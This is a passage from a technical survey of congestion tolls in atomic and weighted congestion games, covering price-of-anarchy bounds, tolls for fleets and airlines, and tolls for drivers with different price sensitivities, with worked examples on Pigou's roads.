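Setting x = 0 gives f(1), setting x = 1 gives f(2), and so on. For ℓ(x) = ax + b, the solution is f(x) = ax + b + av, so the toll is a fixed charge of av. This is the familiar formula for the nonatomic externality, evaluated at the planned load but used here with a different target. For ℓ(x) = x², the toll is vx + v² + 2v, which rises with the actual load.

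We can test this toll on the atomic version of Pigou's roads, with four drivers. Road 1 has delay x and road 2 always takes 4. The plan minimises v² + v + 4(4 − v), where v is the traffic on road 1. This gives v = 1.5 and a toll of 1.5 on road 1. With two drivers on road 1, each faces a delay plus toll of 3.5, less than the 4 on road 2, but a third driver would face 4.5. Two drivers therefore use each road, which is the optimum.

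The proof of the guarantee compares the players' equilibrium choices with the plan. No player gains by switching to a choice drawn at random from their part of the plan, so the sum of x f(x) − v f(x + 1) over all resources is at most zero. By the equation above, the social cost at equilibrium is then at most the sum of the p(v). The plan minimises that sum, so it is no larger than it would be with the optimal loads in place of the planned ones. The ratio of the equilibrium cost to the optimal cost is therefore at most the largest value of

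p(x) / (x ℓ(x)), over x = 1, 2, 3, …

For linear costs this ratio is (x² + x)/x² = 1 + 1/x, which has a maximum of 2 at x = 1. For quadratic costs it is 1 + 3/x + 1/x², which has a maximum of 5. For cubic costs the maximum is 15. These maximums are Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups, here for sets of two, three and four objects respectively.

The formula also shows that the factor of 2 comes from resources with a single user in the optimum, so the guarantee is pessimistic when many users share each resource. If every resource used in the optimum has at least ten users there, the same proof limits the loss for linear costs to 10 per cent.

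### Why efficient tolls cannot do better

Paccagnan and Gairing show that the same factor limits even a planner who can tell every player what to do. When all resources have cost ℓ, it is NP-hard to find an allocation whose cost is within any smaller factor of the minimum.

The proof builds games from blocks of resources in which coordination between players lowers the total delay. The simplest block has two players and four resources, each with delay x when x players use it. Each player takes a pair of resources. The resources can be split into pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If the players follow the same split and take different pairs, every resource has one user and the total delay is 4. If they follow different splits, one resource has two users, two have one and the last has none, for a total delay of 6.

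In larger blocks, h players choose among many ways to split the resources into h parts. If they all follow different splits, the loads look random and the total delay is about 2 − 1/h times the coordinated one. As h grows, this ratio approaches 2 and the loads approach a Poisson distribution. The games link many such blocks, so a player's choice in one restricts their choices in others. It is NP-hard to distinguish games where the players can coordinate in every block from games where they can coordinate in almost none.

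An efficiently computable toll with a better guarantee would make this problem easy. A computer could calculate the toll, simulate players learning to respond to it, and keep the lowest-cost allocation it found. The guarantee covers such learning processes as well as equilibria, so this allocation would be a better approximation than the proof allows. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficiently computable toll, advice to drivers or other intervention can guarantee a factor below 2 for linear costs.

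This leaves open what a designer with unlimited computing power could achieve. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* needs no such assumption for its local tolls, because every local rule fails on the worst games in its proofs, as it does on the six-resource game for two players. For players of unequal size, *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (2023) proves a limit that holds for any amount of computation, provided that the intervention is fair as the paper defines it. It also gives an efficiently computable toll that reaches this limit.

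### Smaller factors on real roads

The worst games have costs that rise steeply from the first user. On roads, however, most of the travel time in light traffic does not depend on other cars. For affine costs ax + b, Paccagnan and Gairing show that the factor drops from 2 to 1 + q, where q is the largest value on any resource of a/(a + b), the share of a lone user's delay that depends on load. If this share is at most 5 per cent on every resource, the factor is at most 1.05.

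For the Bureau of Public Roads functions, αx⁴ + β, the general factor is 52, the next Bell number. But in the data sets that transport researchers commonly use, such as the Sioux Falls network, α is tiny compared with β and the factor is close to 1. If traffic at a road's rated capacity makes the trip take 15 per cent longer than on an empty road, the formula gives a factor of about 1.004 for a capacity of 1,000 vehicles and about 1.19 for a capacity of 20.

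A designer with good data can therefore get very close to the optimum on a busy road network, and the choice between these tolls and simpler ones should depend on factors other than the worst case.

### Best in the worst case, not in each game

Paccagnan and Gairing use "optimal" in the usual sense for algorithms, meaning that no other efficient method has a better worst-case guarantee. In a particular game, another toll may do much better.

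Global information can improve the ratio in a given game by far more than the difference between 2.012 and 2. In the six-resource game, the plan puts a load of 1 on every resource, so the global toll is 1 everywhere, and the bad equilibrium survives with a ratio of 5/3. A designer who studied this one game could exempt p₁ and p₂ and keep the toll of 1 on the other four resources. At the bad equilibrium, each player would then bear a total of 8 and could reduce it to 7 by switching. The good choices would be the only equilibrium, and the loss would disappear.

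A toll with the best guarantee can still increase total delay. Suppose that one driver has to use road 1, with delay x, and a second can choose between road 1 and road 2, with delay 1.41x. Without tolls, the second driver takes road 2, where the delay is 1.41 instead of 2. This is the optimum, with a total delay of 2.41. Under the best local toll for two players, the second driver's delay plus toll is 7/3 (about 2.33) when sharing road 1 and 1.41 × 5/3 = 2.35 when alone on road 2. The driver therefore joins road 1, and the total delay rises to 4, about 1.66 times the optimum. This is the only equilibrium, so advice from a navigation service can't lead the drivers to a better one.

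### What happens to the best equilibrium

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* left open how tolls designed for the worst equilibrium affect the better ones. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) show in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* that under the best local toll, the price of stability equals the price of anarchy, which is 2.012 for affine costs and 5.101 for quadratic costs. This means that in the worst game, even the best equilibrium is as inefficient as the price-of-anarchy guarantee allows.

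Their proof uses games like the one with two roads. All the players crowd onto one resource, although some of them should use resources of their own. Those other resources have costs just high enough to make crowding the only equilibrium.

With two players, a toll's effect depends on how much a user's delay plus toll rises when a second user joins a resource with delay x. In the last column, the delay on road 2 is just high enough to keep the second driver on road 1 under the given toll.

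| | Sharing ÷ being alone | Price of anarchy | Ratio in the two-road game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local toll | 1.4 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A weaker toll | 1.6 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| No toll | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Marginal-cost toll | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Making sharing more expensive protects against crowding but strengthens the equilibria in which players avoid each other. Chandan and colleagues prove that some such conflict is unavoidable for all convex, non-decreasing costs except constant ones. The marginal-cost toll is, up to rescaling, the only local toll with a price of stability of 1, and its price of anarchy is never the lowest possible.

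The marginal-cost toll suits a dispatcher who can start each morning's delivery vans on the optimal routes. The toll with the lowest price of anarchy better suits a cloud provider whose customers come and go without coordination.

Intermediate tolls are also possible. In the method of Chandan and colleagues, the designer sets a ceiling on the price of anarchy, then searches within it for the local toll with the lowest guaranteed price of stability. Between the two extremes, their upper and lower bounds can differ, so they do not always know how close this toll comes to the best possible combination. The bounds are still close enough to show that, for affine and quadratic costs, some local toll improves on charging nothing in both the price of anarchy and the price of stability.

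## Charging players according to their own load

A company with forty vans on a road delays its own vans as well as other traffic, and it already has a reason to avoid delaying its own. A toll on the full delay would make the company bear the delay to its own vans twice. The right charge therefore depends on how much of the load is the player's own.

Suppose a player of weight w uses a resource with total load L, which includes w. If the player left, the delay would fall from ℓ(L) to ℓ(L − w) for each of the L − w units that remain. The charge is therefore

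(L − w)(ℓ(L) − ℓ(L − w)).

When w = 1, this is the toll for players who each add a whole unit. The toll covers the whole player, so it is added to the whole player's delay, wℓ(L). Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden define a player's cost this way in *Weighted Congestion Games*. Other papers count the delay of a single unit, and the toll must then be divided by w.

A player of weight 1 and a player of weight 2 share a resource whose delay at load x is x². The load is 3, so the delay is 9.

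| | Small player | Large player |
|---|---|---|
| Load of the other player | 2 | 1 |
| Delay if this player left | 4 | 1 |
| Charge | 2 × (9 − 4) = **10** | 1 × (9 − 1) = **8** |
| Own delay, all units | 9 | 18 |
| Own delay plus charge | 19 | 26 |

The large player adds 26 to the total delay, and the small one adds 19. But the large player bears 18 of those 26 itself, which leaves only 8 to charge for. The nonatomic formula xℓ′(x) does not subtract the delay a player imposes on itself. It gives a rate of 18 per unit of load, which charges the small player 18 and the large one 36.

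A large player can also pay more in total than a small one. If another ten units of traffic use the same resource, the small player owes 12 × 25 = 300 and the large one owes 11 × 48 = 528. The large player still pays less per unit of load, 264 against 300, and this is true at any given total load if the delay curve is convex.

### An equilibrium where there was none

A player's delay and charge on a resource add up to

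wℓ(L) + (L − w)(ℓ(L) − ℓ(L − w)) = Lℓ(L) − (L − w)ℓ(L − w),

which is the amount the player's presence adds to the total delay there. As with unit loads, the social cost is therefore a potential for the game, and an allocation that minimises it is an equilibrium, whatever the weights and cost functions.

Without the charge, a game may have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one choice. *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) notes that weighted games have potential functions only if costs are linear or exponential, and that deciding whether a given game has such an equilibrium is NP-hard.

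An example with two firms and two roads shows the problem. Road A has delay 9x and road B has delay 2x². The small firm, of weight 1, can use either A or B, but B leads to a private stretch with a further delay of 8. The large firm, of weight 2, must use either both A and B or a bypass with a constant delay of 35.5.

| Small firm | Large firm | Delay per unit, small | Delay per unit, large | Who gains by switching | Social cost |
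|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both roads | 27 | 35 | Small, to B (26) | 97 |
| B | Both roads | 26 | 36 | Large, to the bypass (35.5) | 98 |
| B | Bypass | 10 | 35.5 | Small, to A (9) | 81 |
| A | Bypass | 9 | 35.5 | Large, to both roads (35) | **80** |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last switch leads back to the first row, so the firms never settle. With the charge, the large firm in the first row owes 1 × (27 − 9) = 18 on road A. Its total there is 2 × 35 + 18 = 88, compared with 71 on the bypass, so it leaves and has no reason to return. The last row, which is the optimum, becomes the only equilibrium.

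In other games bad equilibria can survive the charge, as they do when all players have the same weight.

### One rate for every weight

An anonymous toll charges every unit of load at the same rate, regardless of the player. *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games*, by Miriam Fischer, Martin Gairing and Dario Paccagnan, establishes the best guarantee such a toll can give. They call an intervention fair if it treats players with the same weight and the same options identically. This is a mild condition, which the own-load charge also meets.

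Their limit comes from a game with m identical players and m identical machines. The best plan puts one player on each machine. But a fair intervention leaves the players interchangeable, so there must be an equilibrium in which they all use the same probabilities to choose a machine. The expected social cost is lowest when each player is equally likely to pick any machine. If a machine's cost equals its load, that expected cost is 2 − 1/m times the optimum, which approaches 2 as m grows. No fair scheme can therefore guarantee a ratio below 2 for linear costs. The same argument gives limits of 5 for quadratic costs and 15 for cubic ones.

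An anonymous toll reaches these limits. The method is the same as for players of equal weight, but the first step, finding a plan in which players may split themselves between choices, is harder because the minimisation problem is no longer convex when weights differ. Fischer and colleagues replace that problem with a linear program. Although the program has a variable for every subset of players on every resource, they show that it can be solved efficiently to any desired accuracy. The earlier taxes of Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos for linear costs reach the same factor of 2, but may depend on a player's weight.

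So in the worst case, a designer gains nothing by charging players of different weights at different rates. Another advantage of the own-load charge is that once the players are at the optimum, none of them gains by leaving it.

### Fleets that can split their traffic

A delivery company need not send all its vans the same way. Suppose fleet i puts a load xᵢ on a road whose total load is x. Its vans suffer a total delay of xᵢℓ(x) there, and sending more of them raises this at the rate

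ℓ(x) + xᵢℓ′(x).

Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, call this the fleet's marginal delay. At equilibrium it is the same on all the routes that a fleet uses. The total delay of all traffic rises at the rate ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), so the right toll per unit of load is the difference,

(x − xᵢ)ℓ′(x).

A single driver, whose own load is negligible, pays the full marginal-cost toll, while a company that owns all the traffic on the road pays nothing.

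Suppose k fleets of equal size share the one unit of traffic on Pigou's roads. When the load on road 1 is x, each fleet has x/k there and compares a marginal delay of x + x/k with 1 on road 2. The two are equal when x = k/(k + 1). A uniform toll of 1/2, which is right when each driver chooses independently, reduces the load on road 1 to k/(2(k + 1)).

| Fleets | Load, no toll | Social cost, no toll | Load, toll 1/2 | Social cost, toll 1/2 | Right toll |
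|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.375 | 0.766 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.455 | 0.752 | 0.45 |
| Very many | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A monopolist already routes its vans as a planner would, so the uniform toll moves it away from the optimum. With two fleets, road 1 carries too much traffic without the toll and too little with it, and the social cost is the same in both cases. A rate of 1/4 restores the optimum for two fleets, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. With three or more fleets, the uniform toll is better than none, and with ten its error is negligible.

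In the untolled columns, the total delay also falls as fewer players control the traffic. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that on series-parallel networks with one origin and destination, grouping small drivers into fleets never raises the total delay at equilibrium. With several origins and destinations, grouping can raise it, even if delays are linear.

### When a fleet can influence its own toll

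A fleet large enough to affect the delay may also be large enough to affect the toll. Brueckner and Verhoef (2009), in *Manipulable Congestion Tolls*, point out that studies of large players usually overlook this. If the authority updates the rate (x − xᵢ)ℓ′(x) as traffic changes, a fleet can work out the formula and hold back some vans to lower the toll on the rest. The fleet gains from this if delays rise faster than linearly, but not if they are linear, since the rate then depends only on other people's traffic.

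Suppose road 1 has delay x² when its load is x, road 2 has a constant delay of 1, and two fleets each control half of one unit of traffic. The optimum puts 0.577 on road 1, for a social cost of 0.615. Without a toll, the load on road 1 is 0.707 and the social cost is 0.646. If both fleets take the toll rate as given, the toll produces the optimum. If both anticipate how their own loads change the rate, they reduce the load on road 1 to 0.535 and the social cost is 0.618, which loses about a tenth of the possible gain.

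Brueckner and Verhoef's remedy is to announce a formula for the whole bill. Writing y for the other players' load, x − xᵢ, one version is

y(ℓ(x) − ℓ(y)).

This is the same charge as for a player of weight w, with w = xᵢ. Each extra unit raises the bill by yℓ′(x), which is exactly the right rate, so a fleet that reduces its delay plus its bill also reduces the social cost. In the example, each fleet pays 0.072, a quarter less than the 0.096 it would pay if the final rate applied to every unit.

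If traffic is splittable and the total delay on each road is smooth and convex, every equilibrium under this charge is optimal, because fleets can shift traffic in small amounts.

Brueckner and Verhoef also looked for a formula that gives every carrier the same rate. For two equal carriers and a delay of αxᵈ, the rate αd/(2 + d) · xᵈ works. On Pigou's original roads this is x/3, and two equal fleets that know the formula settle at the even split. When carriers differ in size, no common formula works at all loads. The authority can construct one that works at the optimum, but only after calculating the optimum, and then it could just as well announce a fixed toll. A fleet can influence a fixed toll only by misleading the authority about its own costs.

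### The same toll for fleets and single drivers

Many roads carry both fleets and individual drivers, and a toll gate may be unable to distinguish them. Yang and Zhang (2008), in *Existence of anonymous link tolls for system optimum on networks*, show that marginal-cost pricing with such mixed traffic would need a different toll for each class of user. But they prove that nonnegative tolls that are the same for everyone can also make the optimum an equilibrium.

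Suppose a fleet controls 0.6 of the traffic on Pigou's roads and single drivers make up the other 0.4. Without a toll, all the single drivers take road 1, the fleet adds 0.3, and the social cost is 0.79. In the optimum with the single drivers on road 1, the fleet sends only 0.1 along it. The own-load rates would be 0.5 for a single driver and 0.4 for the fleet, but charging everyone 0.4 is enough to produce this optimum. The fleet's marginal cost on road 1 is then 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1, the same as on road 2. The single drivers pay less than the cost they impose on others, but they still take road 1, as they do in this optimum.

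In *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, Swamy independently reached the same result and extended it to players who differ in how they weigh delay against money. The designer treats the optimal load on each road as its capacity. A convex program then divides these capacities among the players, and the toll on each road is the shadow price of its capacity, meaning the saving from a slight increase in that capacity. The method works for any mixture of fleets and single drivers, with any origins and destinations.

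These tolls are fixed and need global information, so they have the same weaknesses as other fixed tolls when demand changes. Swamy's guarantee also applies to some equilibrium but not necessarily every one, and games with splittable traffic can have several. Bhaskar and colleagues note that with affine delays, each road has the same delay in every equilibrium. For other costs, *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank--Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2026) identifies when the cost functions and the number of players guarantee a single equilibrium whatever routes are open to each player, so a designer can check for uniqueness without knowing where the fleets drive.

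Vehicles may also differ in how much they slow others down. Lazar and Pedarsani (2021) note in *Anonymous Tolling for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* that optimal tolls for such traffic are unknown except under very restrictive assumptions.

### Do airlines count the delays they cause themselves?

The case for lower tolls on large players assumes that they take into account the delays they cause themselves. Economists have debated this assumption mostly for airports, where a few airlines operate many of the flights. *Airport Congestion Management* (Brueckner, 2016) sets the toll at the full congestion damage from an extra flight, to airlines and passengers, multiplied by one minus the carrier's share of flights. *Congesting the commons* gives an example from Newark, where Continental Airlines scheduled 79 per cent of the flights. Continental would pay 21 per cent of the damage per flight,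 while an airline with 1 per cent of the flights would pay 99 per cent.

Joseph Daniel first recognized that airlines might take into account the delays they cause their own flights, but argued in 1995 that in practice they do not. At Minneapolis–St Paul, the dominant carrier, Northwest, bunched its flights into peaks that seemed too sharp for an airline trying to avoid delaying itself. Daniel argued that Northwest did this because small rivals would fill any gap it left.

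Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?*, derive both positions from one model. If two equal airlines each take the other's schedule as given, each takes into account half the congestion damage its flights cause and should pay a toll for the other half. If a fringe of small airlines replaces one of them, the small airlines add flights until congestion eliminates their profit. This happens at a fixed total number of flights, so whenever the large airline cancels one, the fringe adds one and congestion stays the same. The large airline then has no reason to limit its flights, and every airline should pay for the full damage.

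A large airline that anticipates a single rival's response falls between these cases. If delay rises linearly, the rival replaces half of any flights the large airline cuts, and the large airline should pay three quarters of the damage. Its toll also lies between half and the full damage if it faces a fringe but passengers do not regard the airlines as interchangeable. *Airlines’ strategic interactions and airport pricing in a dynamic bottleneck model*, a later paper that also models how queues build up over time, finds that a dominant airline facing a fringe still takes part of its own delays into account.

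The evidence is inconclusive. In *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays*, Mayer and Sinai studied the domestic flights of the major US carriers from 1988 to 2000. Delays were lower at airports where fewer airlines held most of the traffic, as expected if large airlines take their own delays into account. According to Brueckner and Van Dender, this effect was significant but modest, in a sample of more than 250 airports. Hub scheduling had a stronger effect. Hub airlines cluster their flights so that passengers can change planes quickly, and the airlines themselves bear most of the extra travel time. Mayer and Sinai infer that even an optimal congestion tax might change hub schedules little.

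Daniel and Harback (2005), in *(When) Do Hub Airlines Internalize*, estimated delays minute by minute at 27 major US airports and compared models in which dominant airlines consider or ignore the delays they cause to their own flights. Their tests mostly rejected the models in which airlines consider these delays, and they recommend charging airlines as if all the delay they cause fell on others. Brueckner and Van Dender add that a few of the 27 airports showed signs of airlines considering their own delays.

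Bilotkach and Lakew (2019) report that Rupp (2009) reached the opposite conclusion from Mayer and Sinai, and attribute the difference to how the two studies measured delay. Mayer and Sinai had compared travel times with the minimum for the route. Ater (2010) studied clusters of connecting flights and, contrary to Rupp, found that where one airline dominated a cluster, it spread the flights over a longer period and delays were shorter.

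Comparing airports can mislead because those with one dominant carrier may differ from others in ways that also affect delay. A sharp peak does not prove that an airline ignores its own delays, because quick connections are worth some waiting. A test based on peaks therefore needs a good estimate of what those connections are worth. Partial internalization that varies between airports fits the evidence better than full internalization or none.

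Suppose a designer must choose between the uniform toll of 1/2 and the own-load toll on Pigou's roads, without knowing whether the fleets count their own delays. The designer can still ask which toll would do more harm if it were the wrong choice.

| | Two fleets, toll 1/2 | Two fleets, toll 1/4 | One fleet, toll 1/2 | One fleet, no toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They count their own delays | 0.778 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.75 |
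| They ignore them | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.75 | 1 |

Charging too little is worse than charging too much in both cases. With two fleets, the uniform toll has the lower expected cost unless the designer is at least 69 per cent sure that the fleets count their own delays. With one fleet, the threshold is 80 per cent.

Estimates for real airports disagree about the size of the loss. Morrison and Winston, whom Brueckner and Van Dender cite, found that full tolls would do relatively little harm even if airlines count their own delays. Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, call the same error "a costly mistake". They estimate that congestion fees would raise about $11 million a day and produce substantial benefits whichever view is right, as long as the fees match the airlines' behaviour. Where several airlines of similar size share an airport, the two kinds of toll differ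 little, and the full toll is the safer choice. At an airport with one dominant carrier, the difference is large, and evidence from that airport should count for more than the average of 27 or 250 others.

### Mergers, splits and fairness

An own-load charge gives firms a reason to merge, at least on paper. On a resource with cost x², three firms of weight 1 owe 10 each. If two of them merge, their joint bill drops from 20 to 8. The lower bill is correct if the merged firm plans its traffic jointly, because it then bears the delay that each half causes the other. But the firms could merge their accounts and keep routing separately.

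Suppose four equal fleets on Pigou's roads register under one name. The authority takes them for a monopolist and charges nothing. The fleets still route independently, so the load on road 1 returns to 4/5 and the social cost to 0.84, as without a toll. To prevent this, the authority has to find out who decides the routes, which may not be clear from ownership records.

Splitting a firm on paper raises its bill as long as the total delay on the resource is convex. Where total delay levels off, splitting can lower the bill. With a fixed uniform rate, the bill is the same whether or not the firm splits, which is a practical argument for anonymous tolls.

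Charging large users less may also look unfair and can weaken competition. At the rates for Newark, a newcomer with 1 per cent of the flights would pay nearly five times as much per flight as Continental. In Brueckner and Verhoef's analysis, the gap widens further because a dominant airline may already run too few flights in order to keep fares high. A toll that also corrects for this must be even lower, and could become a subsidy. They suggest that the authority could correct high fares with separate subsidies for individual routes and use the airport toll only for congestion.

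Brueckner and Verhoef show that the authority can change a player's bill without changing its incentive by adding any amount that does not depend on the player's own traffic. In the example with weights 1 and 2, a fixed fee of 12 would raise the large player's bill from 8 to 20, twice what the small player pays, without affecting the large player's choice of resource. The fee must be due whichever resource the player uses, or it becomes another toll. Such fees could also help pay for the airport. Under standard assumptions, full congestion tolls can cover the cost of a road of the best size, but own-load tolls at an airport bring in too little to cover its cost.

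## Setting tolls for players who value money differently

A toll calculated in minutes of delay works only if drivers mind paying it as much as they would mind the delay. To a driver with price sensitivity s, a road with delay ℓ(x) and toll τ(x) feels like a delay of ℓ(x) + sτ(x). Sensitivity is the inverse of the value of time, so a driver with s = 2 would pay half a unit of money to save a unit of time, and a driver with s = 1/2 would pay two units.

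The marginal-cost toll is right for drivers with sensitivity s = 1. On Pigou's road 1 the toll is x, so a driver compares (1 + s)x with 1 on road 2 and prefers road 1 while its load is below 1/(1 + s). That limit is 1/2 for s = 1, 2/3 for s = 1/2 and 1/3 for s = 2. If all drivers shared one known sensitivity, the designer could rescale the toll to match it, but the toll that suits drivers with s = 2 is a quarter of the toll that drivers with s = 1/2 need.

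Ferguson and colleagues return to their two-origin example and give drivers from one origin a sensitivity of 2 and drivers from the other a sensitivity of 1/2. The marginal-cost toll now deters too many drivers from the first group and too few from the second. The social cost is 0.710, about 4 per cent above the optimum of 0.683.

The problem disappears if the designer minimises the total money value of delay instead of total minutes. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, cite a result by Dial for this case. The toll on each road is the money value of the delay that one more driver causes there, and every driver on the road pays the same toll. But this goal gives more weight to people who would pay more to save time. Suppose 30 per cent of the drivers on Pigou's roads would pay 2 per unit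 of time and the rest would pay 1/2. The lowest money cost is reached when only the 30 per cent use road 1, which makes the total delay 0.79 instead of the minimum of 0.75. If the designer still wants to minimise total delay, the right toll depends on what the designer knows about the drivers.

### Knowing the full distribution

If the distribution of sensitivities is known, a fixed toll is enough to produce the even split on Pigou's roads. At that split, road 1 saves each driver half a unit of time. The toll has to deter the more sensitive half of the drivers from taking road 1, so it should equal what the median driver would pay for that saving, 1/(2s) at the median s. If sensitivities are spread evenly from 1/2 to 2, the median is 1.25 and the toll is 0.4. If half the drivers have s = 1/2 and half have s = 2, any toll between 0.25 and 1 works.

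Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, prove that tolls can produce optimal traffic on every network with one origin and one destination, provided that every driver has some sensitivity to money. They use a rule that raises the toll on each road with more traffic than at the optimum and lowers it on each road with less, keeping all tolls between zero and a high ceiling. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of tolls stays unchanged under this rule. At those tolls, any road with too much traffic must be at the ceiling and any road with too little must be free. If the ceiling is high enough, drivers would not overcrowd the roads with the highest tolls while free roads were underused, so every road must have its optimal load.

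This proof does not show how to find the tolls. For that, Cole and colleagues use linear-programming duality, which requires convex delay functions and a finite number of driver types. Let dₑ be the delay on road e at the optimum, and let xₑⁱ be the load that drivers of type i put on it there. There are rᵢ drivers of type i, with sensitivity sᵢ, and their cheapest route costs zᵢ in delay and tolls. The drivers' combined cost cannot be below Σ rᵢzᵢ, and it equals that sum only if every driver is on a cheapest route. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

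Σᵢ Σₑ (dₑ + sᵢτₑ) xₑⁱ = Σᵢ rᵢzᵢ.

The dual program replaces the search over routes with a label for each junction and driver type. Along any road e, the label may rise by at most dₑ + sᵢτₑ, and zᵢ is the highest label the destination can then have. These conditions are linear in the labels and tolls together, so a computer can find optimal tolls quickly. It can also find the optimal tolls that collect the least money.

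Fleischer and colleagues point out that to use this program, the designer must already know which types of driver use which roads at the optimum, and this may depend on the tolls. Their own program doesn't need this information and covers any number of origins and destinations. It holds delays at their optimal levels and assigns drivers to routes to minimize the total money value of their travel time. Like Swamy's method for fleets, it treats the optimal load on each road as the road's capacity and sets the toll to the shadow price of that capacity.

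On Pigou's roads, the program allows half a unit of places on each road and assigns those on road 1 to the drivers who value time most. One more place on road 1 would save the median driver half a unit of time. If toll sensitivities are spread evenly from 1/2 to 2, that saving is worth 0.4 to the median driver, which is the same toll as before.

Duality explains why drivers accept their assignments. At the solution of such a program, each driver uses only routes with the lowest total of time cost and tolls available to that driver, so nobody gains by switching. All the places must also fill up, because a plan that left one road emptier and no road fuller would have a lower total delay than the optimum.

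At the same conference, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos presented another constructive proof for many origins and destinations, in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*. They extended it to drivers whose number of trips depends on the price in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Selfish Users with Elastic Demands*.

Fleischer and colleagues' result holds even when the delay on one road depends on traffic on another, a case in which the marginal-cost formula fails. But the tolls can be large. The bound on them grows exponentially with the size of the network, though it does not depend on the number of drivers, and some general congestion games require tolls of that size.

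### Knowing only a range

A designer may know only that sensitivities lie between a lowest value S_L and a highest value S_U. Brown and Marden, in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, multiply the marginal-cost toll by a constant:

τ(x) = κ x ℓ′(x), with κ = 1/√(S_L S_U).

For sensitivities from 1/2 to 2, κ is 1 and the toll on Pigou's road 1 is x. The load on that road is 2/3 if every driver has s = 1/2 and 1/3 if every driver has s = 2. Any mixture gives a load in between, and an equal mixture of the two extremes gives the optimal 1/2. The social cost is 7/9 at both ends of the range, so the worst ratio to the optimal cost is 7/9 ÷ 3/4 = 28/27, or about 1.037.

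For parallel roads with affine costs, the worst ratio is

(4/3) · (1 − √q/(1 + √q)²), where q = S_L/S_U.

To confirm this, suppose first that all drivers have the same sensitivity s, and write z = 1/(1 + κs). On a road with delay ax + b, a driver bears (1 + κs)ax + b. Dividing by 1 + κs gives ax + zb, so drivers choose as if the constant part of every delay were z times its real size. The load on each road changes in a straight line as z changes, provided that every road carries traffic without tolls. The social cost is then a quadratic function of z. It is lowest at z = 1/2, where κs = 1 and the toll is exactly right, and z = 1 means no toll. Therefore

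social cost = optimum + 4(z − 1/2)² · (untolled cost − optimum).

The untolled cost is at most 4/3 of the optimum, so the ratio is at most

1 + (4/3)(z − 1/2)² = (4/3) · (1 − κs/(1 + κs)²).

With the chosen κ, κs is √q for the least sensitive drivers and 1/√q for the most sensitive. Both values give the stated bound. A lower κ would worsen the worst case at the low end of the sensitivity range, and a higher κ would worsen it at the high end. Brown and Marden prove that no mixed population does worse than one where everyone has the lowest sensitivity.

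A fixed toll is much less robust. On Pigou's roads, the best fixed toll when s can be anywhere from 1/2 to 2 is 0.4. The load on road 1 is then 0.8 if every driver has s = 1/2 and 0.2 if every driver has s = 2. The social cost is 0.84 in both cases, which gives a ratio of 1.12. Brown and Marden prove in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games* that no fixed toll can guarantee a better ratio than the formula above with q in place of √q, even if the designer knows the whole network.

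| Highest sensitivity ÷ lowest | Scaled marginal-cost toll | Best possible guarantee for fixed tolls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.037 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.223 |
| 100 | 1.223 | 1.32 |

A load-dependent toll therefore does as well with a hundredfold range of sensitivities as a fixed toll does with a tenfold range. When traffic on a road falls, its toll falls too, which limits how much drivers can overreact if they are more sensitive to tolls than expected.

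The guarantee for the scaled toll requires every road to carry traffic when there are no tolls. Suppose road 2 takes 2.25 instead of 1. Without a toll, all drivers use road 1, which is optimal and gives a social cost of 1. With a toll of x and s = 2 for every driver, a quarter of them move to road 2, because 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. The social cost rises to 1.125. A designer who knew that road 2 was slow could close it or give it a very high toll, but a local formula cannot use that information.

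Brown and Marden, in *Fundamental Limits of Locally-Computed Incentives in Network Routing*, determine which local tolls never do harm on parallel roads. They must have the form

κ₁ℓ(x) + κ₂xℓ′(x), with κ₁ > −1/S_U and 0 ≤ κ₂ ≤ κ₁ + 1/S_U.

Under this toll, a driver acts as if they counted a share sκ₂/(1 + sκ₁) of the delay they impose on others. The last condition ensures that this share never exceeds 1. For sensitivities up to 2, a toll of half the marginal cost meets this condition and the full marginal-cost toll does not. But the half toll is too weak when sensitivities are low. If every driver has s = 1/2, it leaves a load of 0.8 on Pigou's road 1, which gives a ratio of 1.12.

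### Knowing nothing about sensitivity

If the designer has no reliable range, Brown and Marden's universal toll can still bring traffic close to the optimum. It charges for a driver's own delay as well as the delay imposed on others:

τ(x) = κ(ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x)).

A driver with sensitivity s bears (1 + κs)ℓ(x) + κs xℓ′(x). Dividing by 1 + κs, which does not change the driver's choices, leaves

ℓ(x) + [κs/(1 + κs)] xℓ′(x).

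The fraction in brackets is the share of the externality that the driver takes into account. As κ grows, this share approaches 1 for every driver with positive s. Brown and Marden prove that the equilibrium approaches the optimum on every network with smooth, convex delays, for any number of origins and destinations.

On Pigou's roads, the tolls are 2κx on road 1 and κ on road 2. The results for sensitivities from 1/2 to 2 are as follows.

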